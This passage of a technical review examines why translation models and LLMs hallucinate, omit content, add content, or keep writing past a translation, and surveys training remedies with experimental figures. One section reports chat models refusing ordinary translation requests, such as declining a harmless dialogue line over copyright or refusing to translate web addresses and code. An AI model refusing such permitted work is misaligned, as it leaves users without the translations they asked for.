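The simplest remedy is to discard suspect training pairs. In Briakou and Carpuat's experiment, a model trained only on the 750,000 equivalent pairs scored 32.88 BLEU, compared with 31.40 for one trained on 1.68 million mixed pairs. Filtering is still used with language models. *Enhancing Document-Level Machine Translation via Filtered Synthetic Corpora and Two-Stage LLM Adaptation* (2026) uses three automatic scores to remove artificial pairs with likely hallucinations or omissions, then trains a small Llama 3.2 model on the rest.

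Discarding a whole pair because of two bad words also throws away useful vocabulary, so Briakou and Carpuat labelled every token as equivalent or divergent instead. The model received the labels for the source and learned to predict them for its own output. At translation time, every source token was labelled equivalent. This raised the score with 1.68 million pairs to 32.57, close to the filtered model, although the automatic labels were often wrong. On medical text, with somewhat fewer divergent pairs, labelling beat filtering by about one BLEU point. In some settings it also halved the number of repetition loops.

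Kang and Hashimoto's method, loss truncation, needs no labels. It uses the loss itself to find bad references:

1. Train normally for a while, so that the losses become informative.
2. Keep a record of the losses on the last 10,000 examples, and find the value that a chosen share of them exceed.
3. Skip the update for any example whose loss is above that value.

In the headline-generation experiment, the method skipped 60% of the examples. Crowd workers then rated how much of the information in each headline came from the article. Headlines from the truncated model scored 3.79, compared with 3.51 for an ordinary model with beam search and 3.63 for the human headlines. However, the truncated model also used a different decoding method, which drew many samples and picked one at random from the most probable tenth. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of truncation.

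Kang and Hashimoto did not test loss truncation on translation, and Raunak and colleagues mention it only as a possible remedy there. The method is particularly risky for translation because a correct but unusual reference can also have a high loss. A model that tends to translate word for word would assign a high loss to "Il a survécu de justesse", the natural French for "He survived by the skin of his teeth". Truncation could discard that reference and keep a clumsy literal one. It would also miss an addition that appears in many references, since the model would have learned to assign it a high probability and its loss would be low.

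### Teacher forcing

Even with perfect references, training would have a second weakness because it uses teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens at each step. If the model predicts "Do" where the reference has "We", the loss penalizes that one token, and the model still predicts the next token from "We". *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues for language models that this disconnects an error from its consequences. At translation time, the model continues from its own "Do", a situation the training loss never covered. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

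Suppose, as a simplified worst case, that a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token, and that everything after its first mistake is also wrong. A 20-token translation will then have about 2 wrong tokens on average, and a 40-token translation will have about 7. If a mistake didn't affect later tokens, the averages would be 0.2 and 0.4. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) gives a more general version of this argument, in which the worst-case error grows with the square of the length. Real models often recover from mistakes, so the calculation doesn't show how much errors compound in practice.

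Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how often models hallucinate on text unlike their training data. They trained German-English networks on medical text and tested them on software manuals and other IT text, laws, the Koran and film subtitles. Two people judged whether each output was a hallucination, meaning that it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. On medical text, 1 to 2% of outputs were hallucinations. On the other kinds of text, the figure was 33% with label smoothing and 35% without.

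Many of the hallucinations presumably came from the training material. The subtitle "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("we found him") became "Do not pass it." A line from the Koran about not listening to those who deny the truth became "Do not drive or use machines", which is typical of package leaflets.

They then continued training with minimum risk training, which scores the model's own sampled translations against the reference. Hallucinations fell from 33% to 26% with label smoothing and from 35% to 29% without. The smoothed model's BLEU rose from 11.2 to 12.0 on the unfamiliar text but stayed about the same on medical text (58.9 and 58.8), so a developer who tested only on familiar text would have seen no reason to add this training.

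Another measurement helps explain why hallucinations continue once they begin. Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities that the model gave to the reference translation and to a random medical sentence of the same length. The cross-entropy model gave clearly higher probabilities to the reference only for the first few tokens. After that, each new token of the random sentence was about as probable as each new token of the reference. So once a translation has started wrong, continuing it lowers its probability hardly more than continuing a correct one would. Minimum risk training raised the probabilities of the references more than those of the random sentences, which widened the gap.

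This also connects hallucination with beam search. A wider beam is more likely to keep a wrong beginning long enough for its cheap continuation to overtake the correct translation. The table gives the share of hallucinations on unfamiliar text for the models with label smoothing:

| Beam size | Cross-entropy | After minimum risk training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 24% |
| 4 | 33% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 32% |

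Wang and Sennrich conclude that exposure bias is partly responsible for hallucinations, which seems right, though how much it contributes is uncertain. With a beam size of 4, almost four fifths of the hallucinations remained after minimum risk training. More thorough training might have removed more, since this training used only four of the model's own translations per sentence. But minimum risk training also scores whole sentences instead of single tokens, and that change could account for part of the improvement.

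Fine-tuning a language model on translations normally uses teacher forcing too. *Paying More Attention to Source Context* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) included scheduled sampling, a partial remedy for exposure bias, among its comparisons for Llama 2. In scheduled sampling, training sometimes continues from the model's own token instead of the correct one. On sentences that tend to provoke unfaithful output, this raised BLEU from 29.1 to 30.5 for German to English and from 15.5 to 16.5 for Chinese to English. Translation out of English did not improve. COMET, a learned measure of quality, changed by at most 0.3 points in any translation direction, so exposure bias doesn't look like the main problem in this experiment.

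Work on other tasks suggests that the mismatch persists in newer models. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) trained a model for text and images to imitate a larger one, and measured how far their predictions differed on outputs of more than 100 tokens. The total difference was greater when the smaller model continued its own text than when it continued the correct text, and the gap widened with length. Translating a whole document at once also produces outputs this long, but the result may not apply to translation, because a translation model can use the source text at every step.

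### When the prefix predicts the next token

A model trained on package leaflets can predict "machines" after "Do not drive or use" almost entirely from the prefix (the tokens already written), with little help from the source. During training the prefix is always correct, so relying on it reduces the loss with almost no risk. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes a related effect in language models, in which the correct prefix reveals so much about the remaining tokens that the difficult early decision gets too little of the training signal.

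Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, developed a way to measure this reliance. Their method starts from the score of the predicted token and traces it backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides the score among the inputs according to how much each contributed, keeping the total constant. When it reaches the original tokens, the shares of the source and the prefix add up to 1:

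R(source) + R(prefix) = 1

At the first token there is no prefix, so all the influence on the model's prediction comes from the source. In English-French models, the source's share of influence then fell as the translation grew. Part of this decline is harmless, because a longer prefix makes it clearer what remains to be translated and puts more grammatical constraints on the next token. The source's share dropped sharply at the end token, so the decision to stop depends heavily on what the model has already written. This might contribute to omissions if a sentence that looks complete is enough to end the output.

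Voita and colleagues tested the effect of a bad prefix by having the model continue the beginning of an unrelated sentence. The source share fell steeply at every position, even when the prefix was only one token long. But the model relied on the source more when continuing its own translations than when continuing the references, perhaps because its own wording is simpler. The problem is therefore a prefix that no longer fits the source, rather than self-generated text in general.

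Several changes to training altered the balance:

- Minimum risk training gave the source its highest share after an unrelated prefix. This fits the smaller number of hallucinations that Wang and Sennrich found.
- Replacing 10% of the tokens in the training prefixes with random ones also increased the source share. Doing the same to the source reduced it after unrelated prefixes.
- More training data, up to 30 million sentence pairs, generally made models rely more on the source and concentrate on fewer of its tokens.

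These shares describe how the model made a prediction, and a low source share doesn't prove that a token is wrong. Even a faithful translation needs words such as "of", which the model predicts mostly from the prefix.

### The same reliance in language models

Language models process the source and their own translation as one continuous text. Older translation networks have a separate encoder for the source, and the part that writes the translation draws on it through cross-attention. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the lack of cross-attention makes language models more prone to ignore the source. In their example, Llama 2 translated a Chinese sentence meaning "We just want you to honestly and sincerely say sorry" as "Sorry, I'm just an AI and I cannot lie to you." The first word, "Sorry", contributed heavily to almost every later token. But Voita and colleagues found a growing reliance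 on the prefix, the translation so far, in networks that do have cross-attention, so its absence can't be the whole explanation.

A language model can also draw on its prompt instead of the source sentence. Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024), in *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, gave models five example translations before each sentence. In one failure, the model Tower copied the first example's translation exactly. The sentence it was meant to translate had contributed only about a quarter as much as that example's source. Tower is a version of Llama 2 trained further on text in several languages, including translations. It generally relied less on the examples than Llama 2 did, while a version trained without the translations behaved much like Llama 2. Cross-entropy training on translations can therefore reduce one cause of unsupported text.

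Zhang and colleagues tried three remedies. One increases the attention that the model gives to relevant source tokens. Another, contrastive decoding, penalises tokens that would be probable without the source:

score(next token) = log P(token | source, prefix) − α × log P(token | prefix)

Suppose one token has a probability of 0.5 with the source and 0.6 without it, and another has 0.4 with it and 0.05 without it. With α at 0.5, the scores are −0.44 and 0.58, so the second token scores higher because the source supports it. The last remedy, target-constrained tuning, changes the training by hiding some of the prefix tokens and penalising the model if its predictions then differ from those it makes with the full prefix.

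Annotators compared the methods on 100 sentences. Llama 2's original translations of these included 64 hallucinations, and every method cut that number by a factor of at least 2.5. This probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers had picked sentences whose original translations were least similar in meaning to their sources, and almost any change would help with them. Ordinary fine-tuning on translations reduced hallucinations about as much as the two methods that need no training. On a general test set, contrastive decoding left BLEU almost unchanged.

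### Which cause explains which failure

Faulty references are the most plausible cause of small additions in otherwise good translations. A model can add "police said" without having made an earlier mistake, while still using the source for everything else. But imitating references can't be the full explanation, because professional annotators in the 2020 WMT competition found fewer additions in machine translations than in human references. Searching for a probable output may filter out many additions that appear in only a minority of references. A language model that samples its output loses some of this filtering.

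Exposure bias and reliance on the prefix better explain outputs that are wholly detached from the source. Hallucination also depends heavily on the input. With the same training objective, the hallucination rate was 1 to 2% on medical text and about a third on other text. Unfamiliar sentences made a wrong beginning more likely, and the model then tended to continue from it.

The causes also reinforce one another. Training on pairs whose source and target are unrelated teaches a model to rely less on the source, and teacher forcing supplies a prefix that makes the source less necessary. This may be why remedies aimed at one cause leave many errors in place. In Zhang and colleagues' test, target-constrained tuning produced fewer hallucinations than ordinary fine-tuning but more translation errors of other kinds. Omissions were frequent after ordinary fine-tuning. Neither method directly penalizes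 a model for dropping a clause, because neither scores the model's own output.

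## Loss terms that check the translation against the source

Before neural networks, statistical translation systems kept a list of which source words they had translated. For a sentence of four words, the list started as (0, 0, 0, 0). If the system translated the second and third words as a phrase, the list became (0, 1, 1, 0). The system stopped only at (1, 1, 1, 1), and it had to cover each word exactly once. Neural networks have no such list and stop when they produce the end token. From 2016 onwards, researchers tried to restore the check, first in the network and the search, and then in the training loss.

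### Coverage models

Tu, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling Coverage for Neural Machine Translation*, rebuilt the checklist from attention. For each token it writes, a translation network spreads a total attention of 1 over the source words, and these weights show roughly which words it is translating. The coverage of a source word j after i tokens is the attention it has received so far, divided by the number of target words it should produce:

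coverage(j, i) = [a(1, j) + a(2, j) + … + a(i, j)] / fertility(j)

Here a(k, j) is the attention on source word j when the network writes token k. Fertility, a term from statistical translation, is the number of target words a source word produces. The Chinese "jīchǎng" produces one English word, "airports", while "bèipò" produces three, "were forced to". The network estimates each source word's fertility from its internal representation of that word.

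Coverage becomes an extra input to the attention calculation, so the network can learn to shift attention away from words it has already translated. In the best version, a small learned network replaces the formula and updates ten coverage numbers for each source word. For Chinese to English, BLEU rose from 28.32 to 29.42 with plain attention sums, to 29.86 with fertility and to 30.14 with the learned version. Two evaluators checked 200 sentences and found that the share of source words left untranslated fell from 25.0% to 16.7%, and the share translated more than once from 4.5% to 2.7%.

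One of the repaired sentences shows what the method can miss. The Chinese sentence gives a player's scoring average, mentions his operation three weeks earlier, and says that his team has won 4 games and lost 8 since then. The ordinary network left out the team's record. The network with coverage produced "with a team in the period of 4 to 8", which translates part of the missing clause, but a reader could not tell from it that the team had lost eight games.

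The network with coverage still trained on plain cross-entropy. Tu and colleagues also tried adding a term to the loss for each source word:

λ × (fertility(j) − total attention on j)²

This loss term penalizes too much attention to a source word as well as too little. It slightly improved the match between source and target words but consistently made the translations worse. The paper's explanation is that attention doesn't reliably show what the network has translated, because the network's representation of a source word also contains information about the rest of the sentence.

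### The coverage penalty

Google's production system left the network and the loss alone and put coverage into the score that ranks candidates in beam search. According to *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), this score is

score(y) = log P(y | x) / (length penalty) + β × Σ log(min(total attention on source word, 1))

where the sum runs over all source words. The length penalty is a milder form of length normalisation, and β sets the strength of the coverage term. Take a source of three words, ignoring any attention on the end of the sentence. The table compares the coverage term, with β at 1, and the squared term that Tu and colleagues tried, with every fertility and λ at 1.

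| Total attention on the three words | Coverage term in the score | Squared term in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (2.5, 1, 1) | 0 | 2.25 |
| (0.1, 1, 1) | −2.30 | 0.81 |

The minimum caps each total at 1, so the first two rows score the same. A candidate loses points for neglecting a source word but not for translating the same word repeatedly. The cap makes sense because, without an estimate of fertility, a penalty on totals above 1 would count against "were forced to", a correct translation of one word.

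The coverage term can't penalise an invented clause either. Every invented token adds attention to the source words, so it can only raise their totals. This may even improve the score. If a source word has an attention total of 0.5, an invented token that supplies the missing half removes a penalty of 0.69 × β. At Google's usual setting of β = 0.2, that is only 0.14 nats, which will rarely outweigh the score lost by adding a token.

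On English-French development data, the penalty raised BLEU from 30.3 to 31.4. Length normalisation alone raised it to 31.2, so most of this gain was possible without using the source. With both corrections at full strength, BLEU fell to 27.2. After Google refined the model with reinforcement learning, the two corrections together added at most 0.2 points. According to the paper, the model had by then learned to cover the source because omissions lowered its reward.

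The review *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) counts such penalties among the simpler remedies because they work with an already trained system. But they leave the model unchanged, so it doesn't learn to produce better candidates.

### Reconstruction

Largely the same group that developed the coverage model then changed the objective itself. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Machine Translation with Reconstruction*, added a second network, the reconstructor. It reads the internal states of the translation network as that network writes and tries to predict the source from them, word by word. Training maximises

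log P(y | x) + λ × log R(x | s)

where s stands for the internal states, R is the probability that the reconstructor gives to the source, and λ is 1. If the states contain little about a source clause, the reconstructor predicts that clause badly and the objective falls. At translation time, the same sum reranks the candidates from beam search.

This worked very well against short outputs. The table shows BLEU and average length on Chinese-English validation data, where the references averaged 27.0 words.

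| Beam size | Length, ordinary | Length, with reconstruction | BLEU, ordinary | BLEU, with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.9 | 29.1 | 35.46 | 36.34 |
| 100 | 17.9 | 27.1 | 25.80 | 37.35 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 26.6 | 1.38 | 37.77 |

With a beam of 1,000, length normalisation brought the ordinary network's BLEU score back to only 29.50, and its outputs were too long, at 33.9 words. Reconstruction did better because it uses information about content, which length normalisation does not. On the test sets, reconstruction raised BLEU from 30.65 to 31.73 with a beam of 10, and BLEU reached 32.94 with a beam of 100. About half of the gain with a beam of 10 remained when reconstruction was used only in training.

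The evaluators' counts improved less. Untranslated source words fell from 18.2% to 16.2%, and words translated more than once fell from 3.9% to 2.4%. But the reconstruction score correlated more strongly with human ratings of faithfulness (about 0.5) than with ratings of fluency (about 0.3).

In this design, the reconstructor reads internal states instead of the translation, so the network could in principle store a copy of the source in those states and still leave a clause out of the translation. In *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) suspected something similar because the reconstruction loss quickly became insignificant in their first experiments. They switched to reconstructing the source from sampled translations, a method from earlier work.

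Like Wang and Sennrich, they trained a German-English network on medical text and tested it on unfamiliar kinds of text. Reconstruction reduced hallucinations from 35% to 29% of translations but made the output somewhat less fluent. For one German sentence about Turkish production as a share of Chinese production, the ordinary network wrote "1.3% of a Chinese hamster ovary (CHO) cell". With reconstruction, it wrote "1.3% of the Chinese production" but rendered Turkey as "thekei". A statistical system with its checklist, trained on the same data, hallucinated in only 4% of translations. These percentages come from one person's judgements of 100 translations per type of text. The six-point improvement is therefore uncertain, but the gap between the neural and statistical systems is too large to be due to chance.

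Training also seems delicate. Tu and colleagues added the reconstructor to a translation network that had already finished ordinary training. In *English-Japanese Neural Machine Translation with Encoder-Decoder-Reconstructor* (2017), a jointly trained version scored 0.8 to 6 points lower than a version trained in that order in all four comparisons.

### Recall without precision

Suppose a model translates "Die Brücke bleibt gesperrt" as "The bridge remains closed, police said." The reconstruction term is a sum with one part for each German word:

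log R(x | s) = log R(Die | s) + log R(Brücke | Die, s) + log R(bleibt | Die Brücke, s) + …

All the German words are easy to recover from this translation, so each part of the sum can be close to zero, and no part corresponds to "police said". The invented clause could raise the loss only at the end of the German sentence, if the reconstructor predicts that the German also mentions the police. Training can remove even this penalty, because it computes the reconstruction term on reference translations. If some of those contain unsupported attributions, the reconstructor learns that "police said" often has no German counterpart. Meanwhile, cross-entropy still rewards the model for predicting the clause.

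In the vocabulary of information retrieval, coverage and reconstruction measure recall, while stopping additions requires precision:

recall = source content that appears in the translation / all source content

precision = translation content that the source supports / all translation content

Counting "bridge", "remains" and "closed" as the three units of content in the German sentence gives:

| Translation | Recall | Precision |
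|---|---|---|
| The bridge is closed. | 2/3 | 2/2 |
| The bridge remains closed. | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| The bridge remains closed, police said. | 3/3 | 3/4 |

A term that measures only recall gives the last two translations the same score. Reconstruction and the squared attention term do respond to some forms of excess, such as translating a word twice, but that is a much narrower error than inventing a clause. In their evaluations, Tu and colleagues likewise counted source words that were missing or repeated, and neither count includes a clause that corresponds to nothing in the source.

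This emphasis made sense for networks that left around a fifth of the source untranslated. It suits language models less well, because they often write too much.

One could try to get precision by reversing the same method, as Vamvas and Sennrich did in their error detector. To find additions, the detector removes a phrase from the translation and checks whether a reverse translation model then gives the source a higher probability. To find omissions, it removes a phrase from the source and checks whether the translation becomes more probable. In English-German translations, its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, out of 100) was 20.4 for omissions and 6.3 for additions. For Chinese to English, the scores were 36.5 and 3.4.

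The difference is partly due to the test data containing few additions, which made it easier for false alarms to outnumber correct detections. For English to German, the detector found similar shares of both errors (18.8% of omissions and 15.0% of additions), but only 4.0% of the segments it flagged for additions contained one. Vamvas and Sennrich attribute some of the false alarms to differences in sentence structure between the languages. A loss term built on this signal would often penalise words that belong in the translation.

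### Outpredicting a language model

A translation model that relies too much on its prefix behaves like a language model without access to the source. Miao, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Prevent the Language Model from being Overconfident in Neural Machine Translation*, made this comparison part of training. They trained a small language model on the target side alongside the translation model and defined a margin for every reference token:

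Δ = P(token | source, prefix) − P(token | prefix)

If the translation model gives "closed" a probability of 0.8 and the language model gives it 0.1, the margin is 0.7, and the source clearly matters. A margin near zero means that the source has added little. Contrastive decoding makes a similar comparison when a model is already translating. Miao and colleagues instead continued training with a loss that favours large margins:

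L = cross-entropy + λ × Σ (1 − P(token | source, prefix)) × (1 − Δ⁵) / 2

The value of λ is 5 or 8, depending on the language pair. A second version of the objective also skips any training pair in which more than 30% or 40% of the reference tokens have a negative margin, because such references are often unrelated to their source. In one pair, the Chinese sentence is about twins with very different characters, while the English reference is a question about how "your mother" kept the peace between two very different men.

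The table separates the steps, since training the two models together already helped.

| BLEU | Ordinary training | With language model | With margin term | With skipping too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 27.22 | 27.97 | 28.47 | 28.58 |
| English to French | 41.07 | 41.14 | 41.56 | 41.70 |
| Chinese to English | 25.75 | 25.90 | 26.94 | 27.25 |

Three annotators rated 100 Chinese-English translations for faithfulness from 1 to 5. The average rose from 4.04 with ordinary training to 4.26 with the margin term and 4.41 with skipping. The rating combines additions, omissions and mistranslations, so it doesn't show which became rarer.

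The language model may also contribute little to the margin term. For any Δ between −0.5 and 0.5, (1 − Δ⁵) / 2 stays between 0.48 and 0.52, so the added loss is close to half of 1 − P(token | source, prefix), whatever the language model predicts. This loss mainly raises the probability of reference tokens that the translation model has not learned well. When Miao and colleagues removed the factor 1 − P, the Chinese-English score fell from 26.94 to 25.85, slightly below the 25.90 from joint training alone. Much of the gain may therefore come from that factor rather than from the comparison with the language model, which a run with the factor alone would test.

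The margin term does not detect invented content in references because it treats every reference token as correct. The language model's prediction is fixed at this stage, so training can increase the margin on "police" only by raising the probability that the translation model gives the word. Skipping can remove a reference that is unrelated to its source, but not one with three unsupported tokens out of 25, because 12% is well below the threshold.

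### Training against shortened references

Cross-entropy training doesn't compare a reference with damaged copies of it, so a model can give the reference a high probability and still give a higher one to a copy with a word missing, whose probability is a product of fewer factors. In *Reducing Word Omission Errors in Neural Machine Translation*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2019) deleted words from each reference and trained the model to give the complete version a higher probability than the shortened one. They varied how many words they deleted, and the frequency and part of speech of those words.

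A common way to write such a contrastive objective is

L = max(0, η + log P(shortened | x) − log P(reference | x))

where η is the lead that the full reference should have. Suppose η is 1, the reference has a log-probability of −4.0, and a copy without "remains" has −3.5. The loss is then 1.5, and it reaches zero once the reference leads by 1 nat. Unlike length normalisation, this acts during training and is tied to particular missing words.

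Yang and colleagues report that their method produces fewer omissions and better translations than three comparison methods when translating Chinese, German and Russian into English. But all their negative examples are too short, and none adds content that is missing from the source. A model could therefore partly satisfy the objective by preferring longer outputs in general.

Inserting words into references is a natural extension, but realistic insertions are hard to make. Vamvas and Sennrich created artificial additions by deleting phrases from a source and keeping the translation of the full version. A detector trained on these examples did well on artificial errors but found only 2.9% of the real additions in English-German translations and 4.7% in Chinese-English ones. Training a translation model against such examples might fail in the same way, by teaching it to avoid additions it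 would rarely make.

### Making language models use the source

Zhang and colleagues pursue the same goal in language models with their methods for Llama 2. Their attention method changes only the translation step. It looks for the source token that corresponds to the next word of the translation and strengthens the attention scores of tokens near it. On sentences that tend to cause unfaithful output, this raised COMET by an average of 4.7 points across four translation directions. Three quarters of the total improvement came from English to Chinese, where the score rose from a very poor 42.8 to 57.0. On general test sets, COMET hardly changed.

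Target-constrained tuning, which hides some of the prefix tokens, does change the loss. Training minimises

L = −log P(token | source, full prefix) − log P(token | source, masked prefix) + λ × D

D measures how much the predictions with the full prefix differ from those with the masked prefix, as the average of the KL divergences in both directions. On average, BLEU was 1.05 points higher and COMET 0.58 higher than with ordinary fine-tuning of all parameters. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 also benefited. With fine-tuning that updates only a small number of parameters, its BLEU on general test sets rose by 0.5 for English to German and 0.9 for Chinese to English. Predicting every token twice nearly doubles the training time.

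Some of this gain probably has little to do with the source. Zhang and colleagues also tested R-Drop, an older method that runs the same input through the model twice with different random parts of the network switched off and penalises differences between the predictions. It hides no prefix tokens. With the cheaper form of fine-tuning, the averages over the four directions were:

| Fine-tuning method | BLEU | COMET |
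|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.9 | 78.5 |
| R-Drop | 21.4 | 78.9 |
| Target-constrained | 21.8 | 78.8 |

R-Drop achieved more than half of the BLEU gain and all of the COMET gain, so greater consistency may explain much of the improvement. D compares the model's own predictions with and without the hidden tokens. If the model has learned from its references to predict "police said" in news reports, it can predict the clause equally well either way, and D stays small.

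Some of these ideas cannot carry over to the language models of 2025 and 2026. Coverage models and Google's penalty rely on cross-attention, which most language models lack, and Zhang and colleagues note that such methods do not apply directly to these models. Reconstruction, margins and contrastive losses need only probabilities, so they could still work. Developers seldom publish their complete training objectives, so it is hard to establish whether commercial systems use these methods. Coverage checking has continued more clearly in other kinds of language model training, which use word alignments to compute an F1 reward or to choose the better of two translations.

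## Why language models write past the translation or comment on it

In the training data of a translation-only network, an end token follows every reference translation, so no text comes after one. A general language model first learns from whole documents, in a stage called pretraining. The cross-entropy loss is the same, but the model predicts each next token of the document, where more text usually follows a translation.

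Suppose a phrasebook page in the training data runs "French: merci = English: thank you = Spanish: gracias". After "thank you", the right prediction is "=", and a model that predicts the end token there gets a higher loss. If a user later gives the model "French: merci = English:", it may well write "thank you" and continue with the Spanish, because the continuation is as correct as the translation under the pretraining objective.

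### Failing to stop and failing to translate

Bawden and Yvon (2023), in *Investigating the Translation Performance of a Large Multilingual Language Model*, found that BLOOM, an open model trained on 46 languages, could keep writing after it finished a translation. Given a French sentence about a Wi-Fi doorbell, BLOOM translated it into English and then added Spanish, German and Italian versions until it reached the maximum length. After translating a passage about tigers, it switched back to French and wrote more about tigers, including that they can run at over 60 km/h.

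To separate BLOOM's ability to translate from its ability to stop, Bawden and Yvon cut each output at the first newline, or at the first equals sign that introduced another label such as "Spanish:". On DiaBLa, a set of informal written dialogues, this raised the French-to-English BLEU score from 12.05 to 41.36 when the prompt contained one example translation. The cut left the translations unchanged, so most of the lost score came from BLOOM's failure to stop. BLEU depends on the share of the output's words and phrases that match the reference, so surplus text lowers the score even after a perfect translation. If none of the surplus matched, the difference between the two scores would correspond to outputs about 3.4 times as long as they should have been.

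The table gives French-English BLEU when the prompt contained no example. mT0 is a multilingual model that had already been fine-tuned on many tasks.

| Test set | BLOOM, full output | BLOOM, after the cut | mT0, full output | mT0, after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (WMT 2014) | 15.5 | 37.2 | 32.9 | 32.9 |
| Dialogues (DiaBLa) | 0.8 | 22.9 | 35.0 | 34.9 |
| Wikipedia-style text (Flores-101) | 2.7 | 40.3 | 60.1 | 60.0 |

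Cutting the output made almost no difference to mT0's score, presumably because mT0 had already stopped by itself. Including an example in the prompt also helped BLOOM, since the example shows what a finished answer looks like. On Flores-101, one example raised BLOOM's score without the cut from 2.7 to 45.6, but on DiaBLa most of the problem remained.

This kind of cut can only remove text that follows a recognisable mark. The extra passage about tigers, as printed in the paper, contains neither a newline nor a new label, so it would stay. Cutting also doesn't help when the output is in the wrong language. Without an example, 509 of BLOOM's 2,507 English-Hindi outputs were not in Hindi, and most of these were in English. With one example, the number not in Hindi fell to 76.

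### How fine-tuning teaches a model to stop

Unlike pretraining, fine-tuning on translation instructions trains the model to stop after every translation, because each training example consists of an instruction, a source, a reference translation and then the end token.

Alves, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation with Finetuning and In-Context Learning*, fine-tuned LLaMA on translations between English and five other languages, using ordinary cross-entropy. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA kept writing after the translation, and the researchers had to delete everything after the first newline. After fine-tuning, it produced the end token, and its outputs had a length distribution similar to that of the references. This is cleaner evidence of the effect of fine-tuning than the comparison of BLOOM with mT0, because those two models differ in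 more than their fine-tuning.

A translation of normal length can still be unfaithful. When Alves and colleagues put five example translations into the prompt of a model fine-tuned without examples, some of its good translations turned into hallucinations, often copied from the prompt. This happened for 0.12% of general sentences and 2.70% of legal ones. Including examples in some of the fine-tuning prompts reduced the rates to zero and 0.05%. They counted only cases where BLEU fell from above 30 to below 3, so they would have missed small additions.

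Fine-tuning can also fail to teach stopping if the loss leaves out the end token. Training software processes several examples at once and fills up the shorter ones with a padding token, which the loss ignores. Some models have no padding token. If a developer uses the end token instead, the loss may also ignore the real end token, in which case the model gets no training on when to stop.

*Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025), a paper on labelling words in a text, avoids the shortcut because otherwise the model "would never learn when to stop generating text". "Never" may be too strong for a model whose pretraining data already included end tokens. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a training software library, warns that the model may not predict end tokens properly. Hugging Face also tells users to match the end token to the model's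 chat format so that responses end correctly. These are practical warnings without measurements.

The number of languages in fine-tuning matters too. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting the Translation Ability of Large Language Models via Multilingual Finetuning*, fine-tuned the multilingual model XGLM on up to 156 language pairs. In one experiment they kept six languages out of fine-tuning and then tested translation between them. As they added other language pairs, the model stopped copying the source after about 30 to 60 pairs. Outputs more than twice or less than half as long as the reference also became much rarer. Off-target output and repetition behaved differently from each other, as two of the tested directions show:

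| Fine-tuning data | Bulgarian to Arabic: off-target | Bulgarian to Arabic: repetition | Catalan to Tamil: off-target | Catalan to Tamil: repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 language pairs | 10.4% | 1.8% | 13.9% | 11.8% |
| 150 language pairs | 3.4% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 14.8% |
| 150 pairs, plus untranslated text in the tested languages | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 5.1% |
| All pairs, including the tested ones | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 8.7% |

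Practice with unrelated languages taught the model to write in the language named in the instruction, but it did not reduce repetition. Li and colleagues suspect that repetition comes from a poor grasp of the target language, which would explain why untranslated Tamil text helped. In translation from Russian to French, two languages with far more pretraining data, repetition never exceeded 0.3%.

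Narrow fine-tuning can even cause off-target output, where the model writes in the wrong language. Li and colleagues found that XGLM fine-tuned on only 16 pairs often did this when translating in the reverse of its training directions. It scored 13.7 BLEU on those reverse directions, while the original XGLM scored 14.5 with eight examples in the prompt. With 30 pairs, the fine-tuned model scored higher than the original.

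### Commentary, alternatives and refusals

A model fine-tuned as a chat assistant usually stops when its answer is complete, but the answer may contain more than a translation, or no translation at all. In *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs*, Briakou, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined eight language models' translations from English into eight languages for WMT 2024. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to flag refusals, alternative translations and comments, and about 90% of the flags were correct in a manual check. At least one model produced such an output for 5 to 13% of the source segments, depending on the target language. Gemini itself produced the most, while GPT-4 and Aya 23 produced almost none.

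Refusals were the most common type. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mainly refused because of offensive language or copyright. It declined to translate one line of dialogue about alarm clocks into German because quotations and song lyrics might be protected. Gemini and Mistral Large more often refused to translate web addresses and code. Of all refusals, 68% concerned social media posts and only 3% news, so testing on news alone would have missed nearly all of them. Phi-3 and Aya 23 sometimes returned an empty output.

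Comments mostly appeared when the source was short and lacked context. In 83% of these cases, the output contained several translations. For "more miniature stuff", Gemini produced "mehr Miniaturkram" and "mehr Miniatursachen" and included a note that the first is more colloquial. Other outputs had a single translation with a note.

Such outputs considerably affected how systems ranked. When Briakou and colleagues removed every segment that had triggered one, Gemini's MQM penalty for German fell from 2.20 to 1.36 and Claude's from 2.28 to 1.56. GPT-4's hardly changed, from 1.58 to 1.59, which suggests that the removed segments were not much harder to translate than the rest. On an automatic quality score, Gemini was in the top group for two of the eight languages before the removal and for six after it.

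Briakou and colleagues conclude that evaluation penalizes verbose models unfairly. This is convincing for alternatives and notes, especially as annotators marked the verbose outputs variously as additions, omissions or non-translations, with penalties from 5 to 25 points. It is less convincing for refusals, because a refusal leaves the user without a translation, and a score that excludes refused segments measures only how well Claude translates the rest.

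### Does training on human preferences reward length?

Pretraining doesn't explain why a model would add a note on formality. A possible cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to make chat models more helpful. It starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt x, with a label for the better one. A reward model learns a score R for each answer so that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp R(x, y₁) / [exp R(x, y₁) + exp R(x, y₂)]

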